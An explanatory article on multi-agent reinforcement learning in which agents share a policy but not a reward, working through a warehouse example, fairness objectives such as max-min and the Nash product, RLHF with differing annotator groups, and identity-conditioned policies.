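# Different rewards in a shared environment: why one policy can fail some of the agents

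## What does it mean for agents to share an environment but not a reward?

Reinforcement learning trains a decision-maker, the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its environment, acts, and receives a reward, a number that scores the outcome. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, usually a neural network that maps what the agent observes to a probability for each action. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later rewards usually counting for less. Training changes the policy to increase the expected return.

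Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several learning agents in one environment, where each agent's actions can affect the others. The agents may have the same reward, but often they don't. For example, *SHRED* (2026), a method for training simulated road users, puts vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists in the same scene. Each pursues its own goal under rewards that depend on its type, and there is no objective for the traffic as a whole.

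Engineers often train a single policy to control every agent. This takes less computation than training dozens of policies, and every agent's experience improves the same network. Whether that policy works well for each agent depends on how their rewards differ and on what "a single policy" means.

### One reward function per agent

The standard model is the Markov game, also known as a stochastic game. It has a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each step, all agents choose an action at the same time, and their choices form the joint action a. The current state s and the joint action determine the probability of each possible next state. Each agent i receives a reward rᵢ(s, a) from its own reward function. In the partially observable version, each agent has only its own observation of s, which may not show the full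 state.

Write π for the joint policy, meaning the policies of all the agents taken together. Agent i's expected return is

Jᵢ(π) = E[ rᵢ(s₀, a₀) + γ rᵢ(s₁, a₁) + γ² rᵢ(s₂, a₂) + … ]

where the subscripts on s and a count the steps. The reward function belongs to agent i alone, but the joint action inside it belongs to everyone, so agent i's return can depend on policies that agent i does not control.

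Team reward is the special case in which all agents have the same reward function. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) distinguishes the cooperative branch of the field by this single, joint reward. Every joint policy then gives every agent the same return, so a change that helps one agent helps all of them. With separate reward functions, each agent has its own return, and two agents can rank the same pair of policies in opposite orders.

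Formal work does not always separate games with individual rewards from games with a team reward. Hu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, start from a game with one reward function per agent, but they define the optimal joint policy as the one that maximises the sum of all agents' rewards. Summing the rewards turns the game back into a team-reward problem, and the total does not show whether a particular agent does badly under the "optimal" policy.

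A team reward does not make the agents interchangeable, either. Wang and Lawry (2026), in *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems*, give an example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both receive the number that agent 1 chose. Their rewards are always equal, but only agent 1 influences them. A shared policy can also fail a team. Suppose two robots both receive 1 when they take different aisles and 0 when they take the same one. If a shared policy sends each robot down the left aisle independently with probability p, their expected reward is 2p(1 − p), which is never more than ½. Two robots with fixed, different aisles would always receive 1. Both robots bear this loss equally because they share a reward. A policy can be good for some agents and bad for others only if their rewards differ.

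### Four robots in a warehouse

A small example isolates the problem. Four robots in a warehouse each choose once between a short aisle and a long one, so each robot's return is just its reward. Three carry ordinary goods and earn 1 for the short aisle and 0 for the long one. The fourth carries fragile goods and earns 0 for the short aisle and 2 for the long one. No robot's choice affects another robot's reward.

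One network controls all four robots, and its input doesn't indicate which robot it is steering or what that robot carries. It therefore picks the short aisle with the same probability p for each of them. The expected reward is p for each ordinary robot and 2(1 − p) for the fourth.

### When two rewards count as different

Hu and colleagues call a difference in rewards objective heterogeneity; a plainer name is reward heterogeneity. Agents i and j have it if there is at least one state ŝ and one joint action â for which

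rⁱ(· | ŝ, â) ≠ rʲ(· | ŝ, â).

The dot stands for the reward, so the definition compares whole probability distributions. Two agents with the same average reward but different amounts of noise count as different, even though their expected returns are equal under every policy. A difference in one state is enough, even if the agents never reach that state in practice. The definition is a yes-or-no test, so the same authors built a separate distance measure for the degree of difference, which matters when deciding which agents should share weights.

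They list this kind of difference alongside four others. The examples in the first four rows below come from their test scenario, in which two groups of agents move to landmarks.

| Heterogeneity | Two agents differ when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | some state and joint action bring them different rewards | the two groups must reach different landmarks |
| Observation | they observe the same global state differently | their observations list the same items in different orders |
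| Response transition | the same state and joint action move them differently | one group has a higher top speed |
| Effect transition | their states and actions affect the rest of the world differently | one group repels nearby objects, the other attracts them |
| Policy | the same observation leads them to different action probabilities | one turns left where the other turns right |

(Having different observation, state or action spaces also counts, in the rows where those spaces appear.)

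The last row describes behaviour, which is the easiest to observe but a poor guide to the rewards. A survey, *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026), notes that one common policy can prescribe different actions because individuals are in different states. A robot may brake while its neighbour accelerates because there is a wall in front of it, even if both have the same reward function. The four warehouse robots have different rewards but behave identically on average.

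Applied literally, the definition of objective heterogeneity can count agents as heterogeneous even when they follow the same reward rule. If one ordinary warehouse robot takes the short aisle and another takes the long one, the first earns 1 and the second earns 0 for the same state and joint action, so they count as heterogeneous. Wang and Lawry deal with this by comparing rewards after relabelling. They swap the two robots, along with their actions, and check whether the rewards match. The rewards match for the ordinary robots, but no relabelling turns an ordinary robot into the fourth one, because even exchanging the names of the aisles leaves a reward of 2 where a match requires 1.

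The relabelled comparison is more relevant to a shared policy. In chess the players' rewards are exactly opposed, which is about as different as rewards can be, but a single network can play both sides. Murphy (2024) explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that it is enough to swap the two players' pieces in the input, so that the input always shows the board from the side of the player to move. With the board presented this way, the reward is the same for both players.

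Reward functions can differ after relabelling without causing a problem. If the fourth robot earned 2 for the short aisle and 0 for the long one, its reward function would differ from the others', but p = 1 would be best for all four. An unconditioned policy runs into trouble when the agents' rewards make different actions best for the same input.

### Three things called "a single policy"

People use the phrase for three arrangements that have little in common beyond the word "single".

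In the simplest version, all agents run identical weights and the network receives only the agent's observation, as in the warehouse policy with its one number p. *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Terry, Grammel and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual worry that agents sharing one network cannot learn different policies or tasks. It also shows that if no two agents can ever receive the same observation, the network can treat each agent differently. Whether the worry applies therefore depends on whether the input identifies the agent, which a camera pointed at the robot's own load might do without any engineer having planned it.

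A conditioned policy also uses one set of network weights, but it receives an extra input, which can be the agent's identity, its role, or the weights in its reward function. Terry and colleagues call the identity version "agent indication" and prove that a single policy with this tag can express any collection of individual policies. In the warehouse, with the tag, the network could send robots 1 to 3 down the short aisle and robot 4 down the long one.

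A central controller, by contrast, takes in every agent's observation and outputs the whole joint action, so the agents only carry out its choices. It can tell them apart because each has its own slot in the output. However, Amato notes that the joint spaces grow exponentially with the number of agents. If each robot chooses between two aisles, four robots have 16 joint actions and twenty have more than a million. Amato also notes that this approach is typical only of the cooperative case. When a controller faces several reward functions, somebody must also decide how much each agent's reward should count.

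A central controller can coordinate agents' random choices, which agents choosing separately cannot do. Murphy works through the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each may stay on course or leave. If both leave, each gets 6. If only one stays, that driver gets 7 and the other 2. If both stay, they crash and get 0. When the drivers randomise independently, the equilibrium gives each about 4.7. A controller that recommends each of the three crash-free outcomes a third of the time gives each driver 5, and neither driver gains by disobeying. Two copies of one network can match this only if they also share a source of randomness.

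### Measuring how badly an agent fares

To say that a policy serves an agent badly, one has to say compared with what. The per-agent gap makes the comparison explicit. Choose a set Π of joint policies to compare with. The gap for agent i under the current joint policy π is

gapᵢ(π; Π) = max Jᵢ(π′) − Jᵢ(π), with the maximum over all π′ in Π.

Two choices of Π are natural, and they can give very different answers. If Π contains every joint policy, the comparison is with agent i's ideal, in which all the other agents act to suit it. If Π contains only the joint policies that change agent i's behaviour and no one else's, the comparison is with agent i's best response. The best-response gap is never larger than the gap to the ideal, because its Π is a subset of the set of all joint policies.

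Murphy measures each agent's incentive to deviate by its best-response gap, and distance from a Nash equilibrium by NashConv, the sum of these gaps over all agents. At a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own policy, so every best-response gap is zero.

Players can have a best-response gap of zero and still do badly. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. In Murphy's version, mutual defection gives each player −3 and mutual cooperation gives each −1. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, so each player's best-response gap there is zero. The gap to each player's ideal is more than 2, because mutual cooperation would give the player 2 more and defecting against a cooperator would give even more. Mutual defection is also not Pareto-optimal, since another outcome makes at least one player better off without making the other worse off. Mutual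 cooperation makes both better off.

The ideal comparison errs in the other direction, because it can set a standard that the agents cannot all meet. Each driver's ideal in Chicken is 7, but no outcome gives 7 to both. Even when both leave and get 6, each has a gap of 1, and no change of policy could close one gap without widening the other. A positive ideal gap shows that some other outcome would be better for the agent, but it doesn't show that the policy is at fault.

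In the warehouse the two comparisons agree, because no robot's reward depends on the others. The gap is 1 − p for each ordinary robot and 2p for the fourth. Training on the average reward leads to p = 1, where the ordinary robots lose nothing and the fourth loses 2, all the reward it could get. At p = 0 the fourth robot loses nothing and the other three lose 1 each. At p = ½ every robot loses some reward. No value of p reduces every gap to zero, but a conditioned policy does.

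Each gap is measured in that agent's own reward units. Multiplying the fourth robot's rewards by ten would multiply its gap by ten without changing which aisle suits it, so comparing gaps between agents makes sense only if their rewards are on a common scale.

### Three causes of failure

The policy may be unable to tell the agents apart, so it gives the same action probabilities to agents that need different actions. During training, an update based on one agent's reward may make the shared weights work less well for another, even if the network could in principle serve both. Or the agents' interests may conflict, so that no joint policy gives every agent its best return.

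The causes can occur together, and a large gap does not show which are present. On mixed signals, *Personalized Multi-Agent Average Reward TD-Learning via Joint Linear Approximation* (2026) notes that differences between agents' environments can misalign their learning signals and hinder joint learning, although its agents learn in separate local environments and do not interact. The warehouse robots have no conflict of interest, because each could have its preferred aisle without making the others worse off. The unconditioned policy fails only because its input does not identify the robot. Conflict would arise if, say, the long aisle had room for one robot at a time and two robots carried fragile goods.

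## Why does maximising the average reward leave some agents badly off?

The average of the agents' reward functions is itself a reward function, and the best policy for it may be a poor one for some of the agents. For example, the warehouse robot with fragile goods earns nothing when training maximises the average reward.

### A reward function that belongs to no agent

The clearest version of this result comes from federated reinforcement learning, in which many agents learn in separate environments and a central server merges their updates into one common policy. The usual goal is to maximise the average return across agents. *On Global Convergence Rates for Federated Softmax Policy Gradient under Heterogeneous Environments* (Labbi, Mangold and colleagues, 2026) proves what this goal amounts to when the agents differ only in their rewards. Such agents share the same dynamics, meaning that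 the same action in the same state leads to the same next states with the same probabilities.

Suppose M such agents all follow the policy π from the same distribution of starting states. Every agent's sequence of states and actions then has the same probability distribution, and the returns differ only because different reward functions score the sequence. The average can therefore move inside the expectation:

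(1/M) Σᵢ Jᵢ(π) = E[ r̄(s₀, a₀) + γ r̄(s₁, a₁) + γ² r̄(s₂, a₂) + … ], where r̄ = (1/M) Σᵢ rᵢ.

The right-hand side is the return of one agent with the mean reward r̄. Maximising the average over M agents is therefore the same as solving an ordinary single-agent problem with reward r̄, which may not resemble the reward of any of the M agents.

A single-agent problem of this kind always has a deterministic optimal policy, which takes a fixed action in each state. In each state, some action has the highest value under the mean reward, so occasionally taking a different action to help an agent that does badly cannot raise the average return.

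This changes when the dynamics differ. In one of Labbi and colleagues' examples, two agents start in the same state and can take two actions. One action moves agent 2 to a state worth 10 per step for ever and leaves agent 1 where it is, with no reward. The other action does the reverse. With γ = 0.9, a deterministic policy gives an average return of 45, all of it from one agent. A policy that chooses by coin toss at every step eventually moves both agents to their rewarding states, and its average return is above 54. Here the average favours a policy that serves both agents, which it never has to do when the agents share dynamics and differ only in their rewards.

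When agents interact, averaging their rewards turns the game into a team-reward problem, just as summing them does, but the best shared policy may no longer be deterministic. The two robots that have to take different aisles do best under an unconditioned shared policy that chooses each aisle with probability p = ½.

### How much can an agent lose?

The equivalence also limits how far an agent's return can fall below the mean. Suppose agent i's reward is always within d of the mean reward, so |rᵢ(s, a) − r̄(s, a)| ≤ d for every state and action. For any fixed policy π, the agent's return Jᵢ(π) and the mean return J̄(π) are computed over the same sequences, with rewards at most d apart at each step. They therefore differ by at most d + γd + γ²d + … = d/(1 − γ).

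Now let π̄ be the policy that maximises J̄, and πᵢ the one that maximises Jᵢ. Agent i's gap under π̄ splits into three brackets:

Jᵢ(πᵢ) − Jᵢ(π̄) = [Jᵢ(πᵢ) − J̄(πᵢ)] + [J̄(πᵢ) − J̄(π̄)] + [J̄(π̄) − Jᵢ(π̄)].

Each outer bracket compares two reward functions under the same policy, so it is at most d/(1 − γ). The middle bracket is zero or negative, because no policy has a higher mean return than π̄. The gap is therefore at most 2d/(1 − γ).

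The factor 1/(1 − γ) is large when γ is close to 1 (it is 100 when γ = 0.99), but returns grow with it. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 1/(1 − γ), so the agent loses at most a fraction 2d of the largest possible return, or a tenth when d = 0.05. Once d reaches ½, the bound is uninformative because the agent could never lose more than the largest possible return anyway.

No bound smaller than 2d holds in general. Suppose two agents each act once, choosing between actions A and B. The first agent gets a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B, and the second gets 0 for A and 1 for B. The mean reward is ½ for both actions, so d = ½ and either action maximises the mean. Whichever action the policy takes, one agent gets 1 less than it could have, which is exactly 2d. However, large differences between an agent's reward and the mean can be harmless if they don't change the agent's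 best action.

In the warehouse each robot acts once, so the discount factor drops out and the bound is 2d. The mean reward is ¾ for the short aisle and ½ for the long one. The fragile-goods robot earns 0 in the short aisle and 2 in the long one, so d = 1.5 and the bound is 3, while the actual gap is 2. For an ordinary robot the bound is 1 and the actual gap is 0.

Theoretical work often assumes that d is small. Labbi, Tiapkin and colleagues (2024), in *Federated UCBVI*, require any two agents' rewards to be within a constant of each other and argue that environments must be similar if the agents are to learn a shared policy. They measure success by average regret, which is how far the agents' average return falls short of the best common policy's. This average is a good guide to how each agent does when the rewards are close, but when they aren't, an algorithm can have zero average regret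 even though one agent earns nothing.

### Changing the units changes who loses

With three ordinary robots earning p and the fourth earning 2(1 − p), the mean reward in the warehouse is

(3p + 2(1 − p))/4 = (2 + p)/4.

The average reward rises with p, so it is highest at p = 1, where the fragile-goods robot earns 0 out of a possible 2. A conditioned policy would avoid this trade-off, but the designer still has to choose an objective when one policy must make the same choice for every agent.

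Suppose an engineer now doubles the scale of the fragile-goods robot's reward, so that the long aisle earns it 4. The mean becomes (3p + 4(1 − p))/4 = (4 − p)/4, which is largest at p = 0. The fragile-goods robot then earns its maximum and the other three earn nothing, although each robot's best aisle is the same as before. The best value of p changes from 1 to 0 once the reward for the long aisle exceeds 3, because that one robot's loss from taking the short aisle then outweighs the combined gain of the other three.

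In effect, the mean weighs each group by its headcount times the size of its rewards. An engineer who picks a reward scale for each type of agent has also decided whose interests prevail, perhaps without noticing. (Reward scale also affects the size of the updates during training, which is a separate problem.)

Adjusting the weights by hand doesn't produce a compromise either. Any weighted sum of p and 2(1 − p) is a straight line in p, so its maximum is at p = 0 or p = 1. The exception is the one ratio of weights that makes the line flat, so that every p gives the same value.

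### Max-min, the Nash product and their relatives

An objective that isn't a straight line in p can have its maximum at an intermediate value of p. One example is *max-min*, also called the egalitarian objective, which maximises the return of the worst-off agent. In the warehouse, with the original units, raising p increases the ordinary robots' return and reduces the fourth's, so the lowest return is greatest when all the returns are equal. This happens when p = 2(1 − p), which gives p = ⅔ and a return of ⅔ for every robot.

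The *Nash product*, or Nash welfare, is the product of all the returns. For the warehouse it is p³ · 2(1 − p). To maximise it, we set the derivative of its logarithm to zero, which gives 3/p = 1/(1 − p), so p = ¾. Each ordinary robot then earns 0.75 and the fragile-goods robot earns 0.5.

| Objective | Best p | Each ordinary robot | Fragile-goods robot | Best p after doubling the fragile-goods robot's units |
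|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Nash product | ¾ | 0.75 | 0.5 | ¾ |
| Max-min | ⅔ | 0.67 | 0.67 | ⅘ |

All three belong to the α-fairness family, which *FairDICE* (2025) uses to learn from recorded data. α-fairness maximises the sum of Jᵢ^(1 − α)/(1 − α). This becomes the sum of returns as α goes to 0, the Nash product at α = 1, and approaches max-min as α grows without limit. In the warehouse, p falls smoothly from 1 to ⅔ as α increases, with p ≈ 0.82 at α = ½ and p ≈ 0.71 at α = 2.

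*Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the generalised Gini function as a generalisation of max-min that takes a weighted sum of the returns, giving worse-off agents weights at least as large as those of better-off agents. In the warehouse, the best p under this function is 1 as long as the worst-off robot's weight is below ⅓, and it jumps straight to ⅔ once the weight is above ⅓.

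These objectives require different comparisons between agents' rewards. Maximising the mean requires a common unit, so that one point of reward is worth the same for every agent. It doesn't require a common zero, because adding a constant to one agent's reward doesn't change which policy has the highest mean. Max-min requires both, because it depends on which agent is worse off. In the last column of the table, each of the fragile-goods robot's points is counted as two. This helps the robot under the mean but hurts it under max-min, where it appears better off and so gets the long aisle only a fifth of the time instead of a third.

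Maximising the Nash product doesn't require a common unit for the agents' returns. Doubling one agent's returns doubles the product at every p, so the same p still maximises it. *Fair Algorithms with Probing for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) lists scale invariance among its reasons for choosing this objective, but describes it as multiplying all utilities by the same constant. The mean and max-min objectives are also unaffected by that change, but of the three, only the Nash product is still maximised at the same p when each agent's returns are multiplied by a different constant.

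The result of maximising the Nash product depends heavily on where zero is on the reward scale. Suppose the fragile-goods robot receives a bonus of 1 whichever aisle it takes. The bonus doesn't change which aisle suits the robot, but the product becomes p³(3 − 2p), and the best p moves from ¾ to 1. The Nash product also requires positive returns, so penalties have to be shifted upwards, and the size of the shift affects the result.

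Where the rewards come from people's reports, people can also exploit these dependencies by misreporting. The owner of the fragile-goods robot gains by exaggerating under the mean and by understating under max-min, where reporting a value of 1 for the long aisle instead of 2 moves p to ½ and raises the robot's true return from ⅔ to 1. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules under which no party can gain by misreporting. Its main example is random dictatorship, which draws one party at random and does what that party prefers. In the warehouse this gives p = ¾, the same as the Nash product, and an owner gains nothing from a false report because a robot's report counts only when that robot is drawn.

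All the compromises need randomness or memory. A deterministic policy that always takes the same aisle leaves at least one robot with 0, so it scores 0 on max-min whether p = 1 or p = 0. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows more generally that randomised policies can be fairer than deterministic ones, and that policies which track past rewards can correct earlier disparities. Without randomising, a warehouse policy with memory could send the robots down the short aisle twice and then down the long aisle once. Every robot would then average exactly ⅔ over the three trips.

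### Training with a fairness objective

Whether such objectives help in practice depends on what agents can learn from them. In *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026) trained seven agents, each with its own network, on CleanUp, a game in which agents earn rewards only by picking apples. The apples stop growing if the river gets too dirty, and an agent can't pick apples while cleaning it. Every agent maximised the sum of all seven returns in one condition and the sum of the logarithms of those returns in the other. The second objective, known as proportional fairness, has the same maximum as the Nash product.

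In the training update, the logarithm weights each agent's advantage (how much better an outcome was than expected) by 1/J, because the derivative of log J is the derivative of J divided by J. An extra apple for an agent that expects two apples counts five times as much as an extra apple for an agent that expects ten.

By the end of training, the agents with the logarithmic objective were collecting about 120 apples per episode, spread fairly evenly among them. The agents that maximised the sum levelled off near 40. Only two of them had learned to harvest, and the other five cleaned the river or did nothing. Their Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents get equal shares and approaches 1 when one agent takes everything, was close to 0.8.

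The group with 120 apples did three times better on the sum than the agents trained to maximise it, so the experiment shows a failure of learning rather than a flaw in the sum as an objective. Xu and colleagues attribute this failure to noise from crediting each agent with the others' apples regardless of what it had done, and say that dividing by the expected return weakened this noise. Consistent with this, when they varied how much weight each agent's objective gave to the others, the agents collected the most apples at a weight of 0.7 and the fewest at full weight.

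The experiment is less informative about the trade-off in the warehouse, where a gain for some robots is necessarily a loss for another. Xu and colleagues point out that apples grew back fast enough for seven agents to put little pressure on the supply, and they suggest a test with more agents and slower growth. They also have no proof that their algorithms converge to an equilibrium.

### Groups of people in place of agents

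The same problem arises with language models, where the agents are people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see two responses to a prompt and pick the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to earn a high predicted reward without moving far from its starting point. If two groups of annotators prefer different responses, there are two reward functions but only one policy.

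Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, present an impossibility result for this set-up. They assume that each group's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of picking response y over y′ is σ(r(y) − r(y′)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). They also assume that data is unlimited and that the reward is linear in features of the response, with parameter vector φ and feature vectors of length at most D. Finally, they assume that one group's preferences are further from the rest than any other group's. They call this group the minority, however many people belong to it.

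The argument begins with the pooled data. A single reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons learns the average of the groups' choice probabilities, each weighted by the group's share η(u) of the data. This average lies at some distance from the minority's own probabilities. Since choice probabilities change only gradually with φ, the parameters must differ too:

‖φ* − φᵤ‖ ≥ ε(1 − η(u)) / (4D),

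where φ* is the pooled parameter vector and φᵤ the minority's own. The number ε measures how much further the minority is from some reference group than any other group is. The last step carries the mismatch over to the policy. A model trained on the pooled reward earns less, by the minority's own reward function, than a model trained for the minority alone, and the lower bound on this loss rises as the group becomes more distinctive or supplies less of the data.

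This loss is the same as a per-agent gap. "Impossibility" is a strong word for this result, because when two groups have different best policies, any single policy leaves a gap for at least one of them. The proof also assumes that one reward function can reproduce the pooled choices, which a mixture of Bradley–Terry models doesn't guarantee.

Chakraborty and colleagues propose a max-min remedy. Their algorithm groups annotators by their choices and fits a reward model to each group. At every training step, it finds the group with the lowest return under the current policy and updates the policy to raise that group's return.

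A small experiment used GPT-2 and film reviews. Four-fifths of the simulated preferences favoured positive reviews, and one-fifth favoured short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long-winded text, while max-min RLHF produced text that was both positive and short. A larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, and GPT-4 to simulate the annotators. When the two groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted their choices with 67% and 70% accuracy. When one group was ten times larger, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing.

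The trained models followed the same pattern. On one data set with a ten-to-one ratio of majority to minority, GPT-4 preferred the single-reward model to the untuned one 55% of the time when judging by the majority's taste and 45% when judging by the minority's. It preferred the max-min model to the untuned one 57.5% and 60% of the time, respectively. Across three data sets and four ratios, the majority did better under max-min than under the single reward in nine of twelve comparisons. So the two groups' wishes were largely compatible, as they are when a review can be both positive and short. The experiments show that pooling can neglect a minority needlessly, but not how much max-min would hurt the majority when helping one group has to hurt the other, as in the warehouse.

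### Pooled choices are not average rewards

Later work found that pooling people's comparisons can fail to maximise even the average reward. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, point out that comparisons record strong preferences poorly, because σ flattens out as the difference in reward grows. Suppose four people have the warehouse robots' rewards, in the doubled units. Three prefer the short aisle by 1 and one prefers the long aisle by 4, so the mean reward favours the long aisle. In pairwise choices, the three pick the short aisle 73% of the time and the fourth picks it 2% of the time. The short aisle therefore wins 55% of the pooled comparisons, and a reward model fitted to them ranks it first.

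Gölz and colleagues call the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average a method actually delivers its *distortion*. It depends on β, which measures how sharply people's choices follow their utilities. RLHF has a distortion of at least about β. When the model also has to stay close to its starting point, the distortion can grow exponentially in β, and for some ways of sampling the comparisons it has no limit in terms of β at all. Nash Learning from Human Feedback, which looks for a policy that no rival beats in more than half of comparisons, keeps the distortion to about β/2. No method can guarantee less if each person supplies one comparison. (This "Nash" refers to the equilibrium and has nothing to do with the Nash product.)

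Max-min needs a good reward model for the group that supplies the fewest comparisons, so it can suffer from a lack of data. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the film-review experiment with a minority that mostly wanted positive reviews and a majority that wanted short ones. As the minority's share fell from 20% to 1%, the minority's average score under max-min fell from 0.673 to 0.590. With the true reward functions, max-min would have reached 0.808.

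The fix assumes that the groups share some tastes. One layer of the reward model is trained on everybody's comparisons, and only a small part on top is specific to each group. Minority scores rose to 0.725 at a 20% share and 0.687 at 1%. On school mathematics problems, where the minority wanted detailed explanations, sharing helped at shares up to 10% but did worse than plain max-min at 15% and 20%. This is roughly what one would expect, since data from other groups helps when a group has little of its own.

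Max-min also has a problem that more data wouldn't solve. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so the fitted rewards are unique only up to an added constant, as Gölz and colleagues note. Adding a constant to one group's rewards can change which group has the lowest return, which is the group max-min must identify. Someone has to set a zero for each group by convention, for instance by giving the untuned model's responses an average reward of zero.

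Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, separate the statistical problem of learning the parties' rewards from the choice of objective. In their example, half the population values options A, B and C at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half values them at 0, ½ and 1. Pooled comparisons produce a three-way tie, so a single reward model can't identify B as the compromise. If the data records which party made each comparison, an algorithm can learn both reward functions and then apply the Nash product or max-min, which Zhong and colleagues say will select B. But a coin toss between A and C also gives both parties ½ in expectation, so it scores the same as B under any objective defined on expected returns, even if the parties see a difference.

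There are proven guarantees for the mean, the Nash product and max-min, provided that the data identifies the parties and nobody answers strategically. Whoever trains the model chooses which of the three to use, commonly without stating the choice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a reward model fitted to pooled labels as optimising an implicit aggregation rule, and notes that parts of the case for more explicit alternatives are not yet settled practice.

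### Disagreement about what is fair

Even when the choice is explicit, someone still has to make it. In the warehouse, every value of p is Pareto-optimal because any change helps some robots and hurts others, so Pareto optimality can't be used to choose between them. In the original units, the α-fairness family narrows the range to values of p between ⅔ and 1. A fragile-goods owner can argue for ⅔ and the other owners for 1, each on a respectable principle.

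*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which such principles select the same outcome. If one outcome gives two players 15 and 10 and another gives them 1 and 11, the first has the higher total, minimum and product, so the second player has no impartial argument for the outcome that gives them 11. The paper also describes a game in which the principles select different outcomes. Two players gain only if they choose the same concert, and they favour different ones. One concert maximises the sum of their payoffs, the other maximises the smaller payoff, and a coin toss that both players can see maximises the Nash product.

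Some disagreements are about how a policy is chosen rather than its outcomes. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) compares the usual objectives with a standard based on each agent's influence over the decision. By that standard, a policy with equal returns could still be unfair if some agents had no say in choosing it.

When one designer trains one policy for everybody, the policy will be consistent with itself, though the parties may resent the designer's choice. Stastny and colleagues study what happens when different companies train their agents separately. If one agent has learned to maximise the sum of the payoffs and the other to maximise the smaller payoff, they go to different concerts and both lose, although each was trained to cooperate. They call this normative disagreement, and found that standard methods for training cooperative agents fail in such games.

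They then built agents that can switch between several welfare functions depending on how the other player behaves. These agents cooperated significantly more often, because two players who accept some of the same welfare functions can settle on one of them. However, an agent that accepts many functions can end up using whichever one suits a stubborn opponent, and it will sometimes fail to reach any agreement if it accepts only a few.

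## When does telling the policy which agent it controls solve the problem?

The warehouse robots need a compromise only because the network has to give all four of them the same p. Adding a few numbers to the network's input to identify the robot would remove that restriction. Such an input can help a great deal even when all the agents share the same reward, as a small team game shows.

### The price of treating every agent alike

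*Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhong, Kuba and colleagues, 2023) describes a game with an even number n of agents, one state and two actions, 0 and 1. Every agent receives 1 if the first half choose 0 and the second half choose 1, or the reverse. Otherwise, every agent receives 0. Agents with separate policies can settle on one of the two winning patterns in advance and receive 1 every time.

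Suppose instead that one policy controls all the agents and gets the same input for each. It chooses 0 with some probability θ, and the agents' random choices are independent. A particular pattern with n/2 zeros and n/2 ones then comes up with probability θ^(n/2) · (1 − θ)^(n/2). Two patterns win, so the expected reward is

J(θ) = 2 [θ(1 − θ)]^(n/2).

The product θ(1 − θ) is largest at θ = ½, where it equals ¼. The shared policy can therefore achieve at most 2 · (¼)^(n/2) = 2/2ⁿ, while the optimum is 1.

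For n = 2 this is ½, the same limit as for the two robots that have to take different aisles. For n = 4 it is ⅛, and for n = 10 it is 1/512, or about 0.2% of the optimum. A deterministic shared policy would earn nothing, because every agent would choose the same action. A common coin toss doesn't help either, because the agents would all see the same result and still have no way to divide up the roles.

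The agents in this game have a team reward, so the whole loss comes from the policy's inability to tell them apart.

This result is a worst case, though, because only two of the 2ⁿ joint actions earn anything. If the team were rewarded for any even split, ten agents tossing coins would succeed 252 times in 1,024, or about a quarter of the time. Agents can also do better over repeated rounds. Two robots that remember their own last choice can toss coins until they choose different aisles and then keep those choices, which gives an average reward of about 0.9 over ten rounds. Agents in a physical scene also seldom have identical inputs. Two drivers who approach a junction from different roads see different things, so a shared policy can make one of them yield without being told which driver it controls.

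### Identity inputs and reward-weight inputs

The simplest label is the agent's identity. Engineers usually supply it as a one-hot vector, which is a list of zeros with a single 1 in that agent's position. Terry and colleagues proved that, with this label, one network can express any collection of individual policies. If agents have observations of different lengths, engineers can pad the shorter ones with zeros, and an agent with fewer actions ignores the extra outputs. For image inputs, the label can be an extra channel that is all black for one type of agent and all white for another.

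In the warehouse, such a label lets each ordinary robot earn 1 and the fragile-goods robot earn 2, so every per-agent gap is zero.

The alternative is to give the policy a description of the agent's reward. Suppose every agent's reward is a weighted sum of the same few terms, and only the weights differ. In the warehouse, one term is for taking the short aisle and the other is for taking the long aisle. The ordinary robots have weights (1, 0) and the fragile-goods robot has (0, 2). A network that receives a robot's weights can follow the same rule for every robot, which is to take the aisle with the larger weight. The returns are again 1, 1, 1 and 2.

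A reward-weight input also changes what it means to maximise the average. Let w be an agent's reward weights and π_w the behaviour that the network produces when it receives w. Assume for now that an agent's return depends only on its own actions. Training on many agents with randomly drawn weights maximises the average of J_w(π_w) over w. An unconditioned network has to use one behaviour for all w, so improving the return at one value of w may reduce it at another. A conditioned network can adjust π_w separately for each w, and the average is highest when every term in it is highest:

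max E_w[ J_w(π_w) ] = E_w[ max J_w(π_w) ].

When the policy is told which robot it controls, the same objective that led it to fail the fragile-goods robot completely no longer favours neglecting any robot. Doubling the scale of that robot's reward no longer sends the other three into the wrong aisle. Its owner also gains nothing by exaggerating, because a false report changes only that robot's behaviour, and makes it worse.

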